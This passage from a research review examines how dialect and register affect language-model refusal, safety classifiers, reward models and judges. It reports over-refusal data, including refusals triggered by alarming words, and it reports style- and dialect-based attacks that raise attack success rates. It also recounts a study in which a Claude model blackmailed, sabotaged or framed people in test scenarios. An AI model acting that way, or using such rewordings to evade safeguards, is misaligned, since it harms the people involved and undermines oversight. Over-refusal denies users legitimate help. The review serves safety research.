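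Newer models have similar problems. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate AAE tweets and standard English versions on 12 traits. The models rated the AAE tweets more negatively, especially when they saw both versions together. Naming the dialect made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues contrast this with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that explicit prompts produced more positive stereotypes. The results are compatible because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while the newer study named a dialect. Developers may have trained their models to speak well of African Americans without doing the same for AAE.

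None of this shows how dialect will affect refusal. A model that associates AAE with aggression might be more suspicious of a harmless question and refuse it. It might also fail to recognise a harmful request whose wording differs from that in its safety data.

### Native and synthetic dialect

Most of these results also depend on who wrote the dialect text. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Source of the dialect text | Content | Paired with a standard version |
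|---|---|---|---|
| *SORRY-Bench* | Rewrites of standard English | Harmful requests | Yes |
| Haq and Saldías | One invented instruction per dialect | Harmless prompts | Yes |
| Zaghouani and colleagues | Native speakers | Harmful and harmless requests | Sometimes |
| *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* | GPT-5.1 | Open-ended questions | Yes |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Tweets | Everyday remarks | In one of two tests |

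None of them reports results for each dialect on harmful requests written by native speakers and paired with standard-language versions. Such results would give the clearest answer about whether refusal training covers dialects.

Synthetic text may contain too many dialect features or too few. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of African American English features produced stronger stereotypes, so an exaggerated rewrite could make a model seem more biased than it is. A rewrite with too few features could hide a weakness, which is a risk with Xu's machine-written Shanghainese and Cantonese.

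Abdullah and Orji's study shows how the source of test sentences can affect comparisons between dialects. They tested 260 sentences in four varieties on ten open models. The AAE sentences were real tweets, but a language model wrote the versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken vernacular. All ten models penalised both AAE and Pidgin, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Two native speakers of Nigerian English approved the translations, which makes serious mistakes less likely, but part of the gap between AAE and Pidgin could still come from comparing real tweets with model-written Pidgin.

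Harmful requests create an extra problem because the model rewriting them may refuse. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safeguards on image generators, set a target of 200 harmful prompts in each of 14 categories, or 2,800 in all. It kept only the prompts that its translating model had translated into all five English dialects, which left 2,216. Refusals removed a disproportionate number from the most graphic categories, so a test built this way can end up with the fewest examples of the worst requests.

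Real tweets avoid these problems, but they have other limitations. A statistical model selected the AAE tweets in the paired dataset that Hofmann and colleagues used, keeping only texts it was almost certain were AAE. This probably favours writing with the most dialect features. Crowd workers then translated the tweets into standard English, so in these pairs the standard version is the artificial one. Tweets also differ in register from chatbot requests, and people may use fewer dialect features when they ask for help.

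Native speakers can write realistic requests, but two speakers will word the same request differently. Haq and Saldías give this as a reason for using fixed instructions, since uncontrolled wording could make some prompts harder than others. Researchers could account for this variation by having several speakers rewrite every request and averaging over their versions. For a fair comparison, they would also need the same number of standard English paraphrases.

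## Audits of classifiers, reward models and judges

Researchers have tested classifiers on dialect for longer than they have tested refusal. They have also had more writing by real people to work with, because the early studies tested programs that detect abuse on Twitter. Similar programs now screen users' messages to language models, score replies during training and decide in studies whether a reply was harmful. Bias in any of them could make a model less safe or less useful for speakers of one dialect, or make it falsely appear so.

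### Abuse detection and AAE

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five public collections of labelled tweets. They ran the classifiers on new tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and by people who mostly wrote in English associated with white Americans. The largest gap came from a classifier that labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. It labelled a further 4.9% of the AAE tweets and 1.9% of the others as hate speech.

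Nobody had checked these new tweets for abuse, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. The team therefore compared tweets that contained the same word, either a sexist insult or a spelling of a racial slur that many African Americans use casually. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. The classifier with the largest overall gap flagged over 99% of tweets containing the slur as hateful or offensive, whichever group had written them. Since the slur was fifteen times as common in the AAE tweets, treating it as abuse mainly affected AAE speakers.

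These two words account for at most a quarter of the gap, however. They appeared in about 4% of the AAE tweets and 0.7% of the others, a difference of 3.3 percentage points, while the combined rate of offensive and hateful labels differed by 13.8 points. Other words, or the dialect itself, must explain the rest.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two of the same collections but measured mistakes against human labels. One classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Hate speech was a separate category, so some of these mistakes may have been hateful tweets labelled merely offensive. The classifier made the opposite mistake less often in AAE, passing 1.1% of abusive AAE tweets as harmless, compared with 7.9% of abusive tweets in white-aligned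 English.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). Annotators had labelled more than three quarters of the tweets in this collection as offensive, and the share was higher still for AAE tweets. A classifier that labelled almost every AAE tweet as offensive would therefore have matched most of their labels.

### How annotation and sampling create the bias

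Sap and colleagues suspected that many annotators were misreading AAE. To illustrate, they gave two sentences to Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, scored 95%.

To test the effect of knowing the dialect, they asked crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race directly. The table gives the share of ratings that marked an AAE tweet as offensive.

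| What workers considered | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Mentioning the dialect clearly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend someone. Workers also said they were offended less often themselves, but that drop could be due to chance. Some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and a panel of AAE speakers might have rated the tweets differently even without being told the dialect. Still, a single line of context changed the labels, and a classifier trained on the original labels would have learned from ratings made without it.

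*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes later work by Sap and others on annotators' beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could learn to flag a group's ordinary speech while missing abuse aimed at the same group.

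The other source of bias is the choice of tweets. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so researchers usually search for keywords. Davidson and colleagues point out that one collection began with terms from an online list of hate speech, and that some of those terms are common in AAE. The search returned many AAE tweets, and annotators labeled many of them "offensive". Refusal training data probably contains too little AAE, but this example shows why adding dialect text is not enough. If most of the AAE in a dataset is labeled harmful, a classifier can learn to treat AAE itself as a sign of harm.

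### Disinformation detectors in 50 dialects

Most of the text used to train disinformation detectors is still standard English. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors, from older neural networks to general-purpose language models, on 50 English dialects. It used Multi-VALUE's grammatical rules to rewrite true and false items from nine public datasets. Changing a claim's grammar does not change whether it is true, so a reliable detector should give the same answer for both versions.

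Most detectors trained only on standard English did slightly worse on human-written items in dialect. Their F1, a score that reflects both missed disinformation and false flags, fell by 1.4% to 3.6%. The share of disinformation they missed rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and this was the main problem in 33 of the 50 dialects. On AI-written items, the detectors missed no more disinformation than in standard English, but they wrongly flagged slightly more true items in every dialect.

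Training on dialect text fixed some severe failures but generally increased false flags. When the training data contained both standard English and dialects, false flags rose by an average of 11.3 points, largely because of one older detector. The average is therefore a poor guide to what speakers of a dialect will experience with a particular detector.

The team also examined 31,189 errors that the rewriting had introduced. False flags outnumbered missed disinformation by more than six to one. The detectors made 81% of the false flags with over 95% confidence, so slightly raising their threshold for flagging would remove few of them. Tweets made up a third of the test items but 72% of the false flags, so register, as well as dialect, seems to have contributed.

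The dialect text is a weak point. Lucas and colleagues checked whether the features in the rewritten items matched the linguistic atlas behind Multi-VALUE, and accuracy by this measure averaged only 0.20 for human-written items. The task also differs from refusal because a disinformation detector that cannot look up facts has to rely heavily on how false stories tend to sound, whereas a model deciding whether to refuse can often infer the user's intent from the request itself.

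### Missed harm and false flags in image generation

*Not Safe for All* tests a task closer to refusal, which is screening prompts before an image generator acts on them. Besides its harmful prompts, the audit uses 2,400 harmless ones, such as a description of a boy on a skateboard. GPT-5.4 rewrote all of them in five dialects.

The audit covers three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open classifier, LatentGuard compares each prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each filter missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

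| Variety | NSFW-T missed | NSFW-T false flags | LatentGuard missed | LatentGuard false flags | OpenAI missed | OpenAI false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 28.4% | 15.6% | 62.7% | 3.8% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| AAE | 11.9% | 32.4% | 47.6% | 8.1% | 73.1% | 0.1% |
| Chicano English | 23.9% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 2.8% | 71.8% | 0.2% |
| Singapore English | 25.9% | 21.3% | 58.1% | 8.6% | 71.5% | 0.3% |
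| Indian English | 30.6% | 15.7% | 65.4% | 1.3% | 70.2% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican English | 26.8% | 8.0% | 58.3% | 6.5% | 74.6% | 0.2% |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English, but missed less than half as many harmful ones. OpenAI's filter hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but missed slightly more harmful prompts in AAE and Jamaican English. An AAE speaker could therefore get too much filtering from one product and too little from another. *Not Safe for All* describes LatentGuard as "over-flagging" harmful prompts in dialect, but flagging harmful prompts is correct. LatentGuard's false flags rose in three dialects, fell in Indian English and showed no clear change in Chicano English.

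The researchers tested whether any unfamiliar text would have the same effect by adding random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false flags, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the increase for AAE and Chicano English.

The rewrites may still have changed more than dialect. In one harmful prompt, a boy described as "exhausted" became "tired as hell" in the AAE version. The harmless Chicano English prompts averaged 0.61 on a measure of similarity in meaning to their originals, barely above the 0.56 for two different prompts on the same kind of subject. They scored lowest of all the rewrites and also had the most false flags. A separate check, in which another model translated the dialect prompts back into standard English, found little change in meaning. Native speakers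 did not check any of the rewrites.

The audit also provides some evidence that the cause is a lack of dialect in the training data. The researchers retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on standard English alone and measured its accuracy separately on the harmful and harmless prompts in each variety. Average accuracy was 95%, but accuracy in the worst of these groups was 68%. When 1% of the roughly 4,000 training prompts (about 40) were in dialects, accuracy in the worst group was above 99%. However, the same model wrote the dialect prompts in both the training and test sets, so real speakers' prompts would probably be harder to classify.

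### One threshold, two dialects

None of these combinations of filter and dialect showed a clear increase in both kinds of error. Both can increase, though, as an invented example shows. A classifier gives each message a score from 0 to 100 and flags anything scoring 50 or more. Researchers test it on 100 harmless and 100 harmful messages in each of two dialects, A and B, and get these scores.

| Messages | 0–29 | 30–49 | 50–69 | 70–100 | Error at a threshold of 50 |
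|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A, harmless | 80 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 5% falsely flagged |
| Dialect A, harmful | 2 | 8 | 20 | 70 | 10% missed |
| Dialect B, harmless | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 20% falsely flagged |
| Dialect B, harmful | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30% missed |

In dialect B, the classifier scores harmless messages too high because it treats some ordinary features of the dialect as signs of abuse. It also scores harmful messages too low because it misses some of the threats and insults that speakers use. The scores for the two kinds of message overlap more than in dialect A, so false positives and false negatives are both more common.

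Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and no threshold makes the classifier work as well for dialect B as it already does for dialect A. At a threshold of 70, it would falsely flag 5% of harmless messages in dialect B, the same as dialect A's rate at 50, but it would miss 70% of the harmful ones. At 30, it would miss only 10% of the harmful messages but flag half of the harmless ones.

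The problem would be easier to fix if every score in dialect B were 20 points too high. False flags would rise and missed harm would fall, much as they did with NSFW-T and AAE, and raising the threshold for dialect B by 20 points would undo both changes. But a product would have to identify the dialect first, and an attacker could imitate whichever dialect had the more lenient threshold.

False flags also matter more when harm is rare. If 2% of 1,000 messages in each dialect are harmful, a threshold of 50 produces 49 false flags and 18 correct ones in dialect A. In dialect B, it produces 196 false flags and 14 correct ones, so 93% of the flagged messages are harmless.

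Customers often have to choose the threshold themselves. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). On one set of mostly indirect hate speech, Perspective falsely flagged 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. A lower threshold would have caught much more, because Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. The team recommends that providers give customers better guidance on thresholds. They also found that the services often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate speech, but they did not report results by dialect.

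Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two recent multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. They found that one system had its highest rates of both false flags and missed harm in the same language. They also warn that if researchers report only false flags, the language a system handles worst can seem the most fairly treated. A classifier that recognises almost nothing in a language will rarely flag anything in it.

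### Guard models and harmless dialect

Llama Guard and WildGuard are open safety classifiers that developers can use to filter a language model's inputs and outputs. No published study appears to report how often either of them, or a successor, flags harmless text in an English dialect compared with the same text in standard English. Someone would need those rates to predict how often a product with such a filter would mistakenly block AAE speakers.

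The nearest evidence is from Singapore. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guardrails on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 Singlish texts with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They report that performance fell substantially on these local varieties. But they created about a fifth of the Singlish texts by searching for examples that five filters, including Llama Guard 3, got wrong. This method is useful for finding weaknesses but poorly suited to estimating how common they are. The texts also have no standard English versions, so the results do not isolate the effect of Singlish.

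Some guard models rarely flag harmless professional text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes tests on harmless legal material drawn from the rules of two American bar associations. WildGuard's average false-positive rate was 1.7% on one set and 5.3% on the other, although it reached 50% in one risk category. ShieldGemma, another guard model, flagged nothing in either set, but the false-positive rate alone doesn't show whether it understood the material or rarely flags anything in this field.

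Measuring how often guard models flag harmless requests in AAE would take a fairly large sample. Suppose a model flags 2% of harmless requests in standard English and 4% in AAE. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 1,100 harmless requests in each dialect, or somewhat fewer if they used matched pairs. By comparison, RabakBench has only about 310 harmless Singlish texts. Ideally, AAE speakers would write the requests and include ordinary questions about medicine, crime and other subjects that a filter might mistake for dangerous ones.

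### Reward models

Bias in a reward model can affect refusal more directly, because its scores guide the language model's training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. A reward model is accurate if it scores the better reply higher. The researchers used grammatical and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and both replies in AAE, then measured each model's accuracy again.

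All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English (AAE), by between one and seven percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average drop was four points, or about 74 more wrong choices in a test of this size. Mire and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data used to train reward models contains little AAE.

A few of the errors involved safety. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English, one reward model favoured a refusal, but in AAE it favoured the reply that gave the PIN. Another reward model was tested on a prompt asking where to have a sick dog put down. It favoured a sympathetic answer when the replies were in standard English and a refusal when they were in AAE, although the prompt was identical. Dialect bias can therefore lead to either harmful compliance or over-refusal, but the paper does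 not report how common each was.

The researchers also compared the scores for the same text in the two dialects. All 17 models gave clearly lower scores to the machine-written AAE. With 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, the results were mixed. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The low scores for machine-written AAE may therefore reflect the rewriting as much as the dialect, since people in an earlier study rated text with the spelling changes only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The test on human-written texts had a weakness too, because the texts were not replies to anything and the researchers had to leave the prompt blank.

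When the prompt was in AAE, the models still gave higher scores to replies in standard English. This is not necessarily a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The preference also concerns the dialect of the reply, not whether the reply should be a refusal.

### From a biased score to a refusal

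How much these biases affect a model's own refusals depends on where the biased component is. A filter in front of the model affects users immediately. If it wrongly blocks 5% of harmless AAE requests and the model independently refuses 1% of the rest, together they refuse 5.95% of those requests (1 − 0.95 × 0.99). The developer could eliminate most of these refusals by replacing the filter, without changing the model.

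A reward model can influence refusal only through the prompts that developers use in training. If none are in AAE, the reward model's mistakes on AAE prompts don't affect training, and the trained model's behaviour in AAE depends on how well its training in standard English carries over. If a developer adds AAE prompts but keeps the same reward model, those mistakes become part of the training, so the developer would also need to check the reward model's scores in AAE.

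Classifiers can also filter AAE out of pretraining data. The model then has less chance to learn the dialect, which could make it worse at understanding harmless questions in AAE and at recognizing harmful ones.

The Twitter studies are better evidence of how bias gets into training labels than of how often a current chatbot will refuse AAE speakers, because offensive language and harmful requests are different things. A request for help with fraud can be polite, and a model that associates AAE with rudeness might still answer harmless questions written in it. Haq and Saldías report that refusals fell to near zero when the instruction was in AAE, although that was relative to prompts in which the user stated an identity. If annotators who don't know a dialect decide which requests count as harmful, a model could learn their mistakes through refusal training in the same way.

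### Judge models and measured attack success

Bias in a judge model can change a study's result without changing what the tested model does. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) had five language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten languages and language groups, including ten English dialects produced with Multi-VALUE. The models were sensitive to dialect, but their disagreement with human ratings was a more persistent problem.

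The 2024 version of the paper gives figures for three fairly small models. Faisal and colleagues measured dialectal consistency, defined as 100% minus the average gap in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects. It averaged 96%, so the typical gap was about four percentage points. The models' agreement with people was only about 49%, on a scale with a few levels of toxicity.

A high consistency score does not show that a judge is accurate or that it makes the same kinds of errors in each dialect. A judge that is wrong half the time in every dialect would score 100%. A judge whose errors were all false flags in AAE and all missed harm in standard English would also score 100% if the totals matched. To predict the effect on attack success rates, researchers need separate false-flag and missed-harm rates for each dialect.

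The formula given earlier for measured ASR shows why. Suppose that a model answers 10% of harmful requests in standard English and 20% in AAE. The judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful in both, but it catches 90% of harmful replies in standard English and only 45% in AAE. Then

standard English: 90% × 10% + 1% × 90% = 9.9%,

AAE: 45% × 20% + 1% × 80% = 9.8%.

The study would report no difference, even though the model was twice as likely to help with a harmful request in AAE. In the earlier verse example, the judge's bias created a difference instead of hiding one.

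Researchers can correct for this if people label a sample of replies in each dialect, which provides estimates of the judge's catch rate, *s*, and its false-flag rate, *f*. Rearranging the formula gives

true ASR = (measured ASR − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For AAE, this gives (9.8% − 1%) / (45% − 1%), or 20%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the labelled sample. If people check 500 AAE replies and find 100 harmful ones, the margin of error on *s* is about ten percentage points, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 26%. A single agreement figure for the whole study would not allow this correction, because a judge can agree closely with people overall while missing most of the harm in a dialect that makes up a small part of the sample.

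The bias may be smaller when replies are in standard English, which could be often if reward models favour it. But many judges also read the user's request, so dialect can still affect their decisions. Researchers could test this by showing a judge the same reply twice, once with the request in AAE and once with the request in standard English. Apart from randomness in the judge, only the dialect of the request could cause a change in the label.

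## Retraining on more varied examples

If a model refuses unreliably in some kind of English, the obvious remedy is to add examples of that kind to its safety data. This partly worked for grammar: varied safety examples greatly reduced harmful answers to requests phrased as conditionals but increased harmful answers to imperatives. Whether it would work for registers and dialects depends on how many examples each one needs and how far refusal learned in one carries over to others.

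### Matching safety examples to a style

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. For *When Style Breaks Safety*, researchers fine-tuned three open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on sets of 10,000 harmless instructions. Every instruction in a set asked for the same style of answer, such as a poem or a legal document. The researchers then put 2,134 harmful requests into that style and measured how much the attack success rate (ASR) changed. They repeated the training with 50 safety examples added, either in mixed styles or in the same style as the other instructions. The table gives the change in ASR, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B.

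| Style | No safety examples | Mixed styles | Matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Computer code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Safety examples in the matching style kept the attack success rate (ASR) below its original level in all 18 combinations of model and style, while examples in mixed styles did so in only six. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5 3B with legal documents, where the ASR rose by 44.5 points with mixed examples and fell by 6.4 points with matching ones.

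Most of these results are about preserving refusals a model already gave. The Shakespearean English result is closer to the problem of missing coverage, because the original Llama and Qwen models often complied with harmful requests that asked for an answer in that style. Fifty matching examples cut the ASR by 34 points in Llama and by about 50 in Qwen, so a small number of examples can sometimes close an existing gap.

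A smaller experiment suggests that the models learned more than a fixed phrase. After Llama was fine-tuned on instructions that all asked for a list in the same words, it also became less safe when a harmful request asked for a list in different words. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared only the opening word.

Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the first few words of a reply can also preserve refusal. This method kept the rise in attack success rate below three points for every combination of model and style except Gemma 3 with Shakespearean English, where the rate rose by 26.7 points. However, the models usually learned the new style less well.

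Fifty examples may not be enough for a dialect, because "style" here means an instruction about the answer, whereas a dialect changes grammar, vocabulary and spelling throughout the request. The researchers measured the quality of answers to ordinary instructions but not how often the model refused harmless requests, and a model trained on the matching examples might refuse to draft a harmless legal document about a crime.

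### Fluency and false safety in Hausa

A model's refusal rate in a language can be misleading if the model barely knows that language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, retrained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a major West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset, each pairing a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Human editors then corrected 3,000 of the translations, fixing the grammar, adjusting the formality and replacing details specific to Western countries. The editors also checked that the preferred response was a proper refusal, and restored the harmful intent of the rejected one where the translation had softened it.

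The team tried supervised fine-tuning alone and supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. They tried each method with the corrected examples and with all 10,000 examples. They then used Gemini to judge the replies to 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. Middling replies received half credit for helpfulness and language quality.

| Training in Hausa | Harmful prompts "refused" | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
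|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Supervised, corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Supervised, all examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Supervised and preference, corrected examples | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Supervised and preference, all examples | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

The model had a perfect refusal rate before this training. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, it replied with a garbled description of the shop. The judge counted any harmless reply as a refusal, including replies that were harmless only because the model's Hausa was poor.

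Supervised training taught the model to write recognisable refusals but also made it refuse many more harmless prompts. Preference training seems to fix this, and Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that it teaches the model when to refuse. It may instead have mostly undone the supervised training. The preference-trained models score almost the same as the untrained model on every measure, and some of their published replies are nearly identical to that model's.

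The false-refusal rates also look too low. The judge labelled each reply to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and counted unhelpful non-answers as refused. If the untrained model's published rate of 9.6% covered all such replies, the other 90.4% would each have earned at least half credit, for a helpfulness score of at least 45.2%. The reported score is 25.6%, which is possible only if at least 48.8% of the replies were refusals or non-answers. The published rates are therefore probably based on a narrower definition of refusal or contain an error.

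Even the helpfulness scores may be too high. One prompt asked about a dish made from millet. The model replied fluently that the dish was an organisation that looks after animals, and the judge rated the reply helpful.

### Over-refusal and missed harm in ten languages

*AfriGuard* found the same problem more widely when it compared replies in ten African languages with replies to English translations of the same prompts. Models often failed to help with harmful requests because their replies were incomplete or incoherent, which the paper calls "incidental non-assistance". A judge model scored Llama 3.1 8B's handling of safety at 32.2 out of 100 in the African languages and 76.0 in English, and its language quality at 8.4 and 74.1. GPT-5.6 Luna's safety scores were much closer, at 96.7 and 98.8, so the gap is not inevitable.

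Among separate safety classifiers, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests in the African languages, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones.

The researchers found another form of over-refusal when they tested models as judges. Claude Fable 5 failed to give a judgement for 3.4% of harmless prompts in English and 10.8% of those in African languages, even after repeated attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash always judged the harmless prompts, but its failure rate for harmful ones rose from 5.2% in English to 36.3% in the African languages. A study that drops these cases may leave out many of the prompts that matter most.

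Retraining helped some models. After fine-tuning on *AfriGuard*'s prompts and responses, the small multilingual model Tiny Aya Earth gave fewer incoherent replies and refused properly more often. Its score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. A count of unhelpful replies to harmful requests could have missed the change from incoherent replies to refusals, since both are unhelpful.

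Large models generally understand African American English (AAE) much better than Qwen2.5 understands Hausa, so incoherent replies are less likely to distort tests of AAE. They could still distort tests of small models, or of creoles such as Nigerian Pidgin.

### Transfer to languages left out of training

Developers would need fewer examples if refusal learned in one variety carried over to others. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that support refusal in several languages. They first identified neurons, the model's individual units, that contributed more to refusals than to ordinary answers. They then traced connections between these neurons in neighbouring layers, keeping pairs that were active together or in which changing one affected the other. Some of these pathways were the same in English and another language.

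The team tested whether the shared pathways mattered by replacing their activity with the average seen in harmless conversations. This raised Qwen3 8B's average ASR in non-English languages from 32.5% to 91.7% on a translated AdvBench. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways barely changed it. The shared pathways therefore seem important for refusal in those languages, though other parts of the model may contribute too.

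Miao and colleagues next retrained only the pathways that support refusal in English, which make up less than 1% of each model's parameters. They used harmful requests paired with safe replies, in English and in translation. To test transfer, they trained Gemma 2 9B on all the languages except one and measured the ASR in the one left out.

| Language left out | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after |
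|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.81% | 1.35% | 13.02% | 7.30% |
| Korean | 4.81% | 0.58% | 10.16% | 1.90% |
| Afrikaans | 2.69% | 0.19% | 4.44% | 2.86% |
| Hungarian | 2.12% | 0.58% | 9.21% | 4.44% |
| Nepali | 3.85% | 0.58% | 13.65% | 2.86% |
| **Average** | **3.66%** | **0.66%** | **10.10%** | **3.87%** |

The attack success rate fell in every language on both tests. Nepali may have benefited from Bengali, a related language that was still in the training data, but Korean had no close relative there and improved about as much. This is good evidence that safety data do not have to include every language.

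The individual figures are less certain. The original Gemma model's ASR for Bengali on MultiJail is 13.0% here but 20.3% in another of the paper's comparisons, a difference larger than the improvement from retraining. The ASR could also fall because a model refuses more requests of every kind. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests changed little in the models the team checked, but few of the test questions resemble harmful requests.

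Leaving out one language is also a fairly easy test of transfer, because the model still learned refusals in several others. Refusals might transfer more easily to English dialects, which share far more with standard English than Korean does. But similarity does not guarantee transfer. In Klerings and colleagues' retraining, refusal learned from imperatives barely carried over to conditionals.

### Teaching the reasons for refusing

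A model that learned why certain requests are harmful might depend less on their wording. Kim and Kim (2026) tested a simple version of this idea in *Refuse without Refusal* by editing the responses in 256 safety examples. Most responses began with a stock refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then gave a reason. The researchers removed or changed one part at a time, then trained four pretrained models on the edited examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with requests from two harmful sets and with XSTest's harmless requests, which contain alarming words.

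| Response in the safety data | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Varied refusals and reason | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased harmful compliance on one test. Writing the refusal in 15 ways helped less. Results for harmless requests were best when the reasons named the specific action, such as counterfeiting money, rather than just "this kind of behaviour".

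Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals encourage a model to associate refusing with alarming words. To test this, they added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model complied with 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", compared with 88% to 90% when they used other words. The rates come from only 50 requests, but they suggest a model can pick up a misleading cue from about 50 training examples.

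On four tests that included jailbreaks, Llama's average rate of harmful compliance in the study was 20% after training with reasons only and 21% after training with stock refusals and reasons. Teaching reasons helped the model answer harmless requests but made little difference to how well it recognised disguised harmful ones. The study therefore does not show that teaching reasons makes refusal reliable when harmful requests take unfamiliar forms.

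Research on a different kind of behaviour gives stronger evidence that training on reasons generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could pursue its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15%. When the responses in the examples also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

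A much smaller dataset worked equally well, though it looked quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The researchers had a model revise each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the content of the answers seems to have mattered a lot.

These results do not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the revisions could have improved the answers in other ways. The experiments also tested a model's own actions, not its responses to harmful requests, and did not compare dialects. A model that can explain why fraud is wrong may still fail to recognize a request for help with fraud when it is written as a poem.

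### Coverage or transfer

By sampling more varieties, developers can target a known weakness, and the results for matching styles suggest that a few dozen examples can be enough. But no dataset can include every form a request might take. The 50 dialects that Multi-VALUE covers, the eight grammatical forms that Klerings and colleagues tested, and five registers make 50 × 8 × 5 = 2,000 combinations. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests for each, the dataset would need 200,000 examples and would still not cover verse, which an attacker could use.

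Training on known failures can also hide others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people. Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. A developer who adds AAE to the safety data and then tests only in AAE could similarly miss failures in other dialects.

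Developers can't list every variety of language, so relying on transfer is useful, and the held-out languages show that it can work. But assuming that it has worked is risky, because transfer to Korean is weak evidence of transfer to AAE, verse or legal prose, and reasons that prevent blackmail may not help a model recognise harm in unfamiliar wording. Some developers' models refuse harmful requests written in verse far more reliably than others, so broad refusal is achievable, but outsiders cannot tell which approach produced it.

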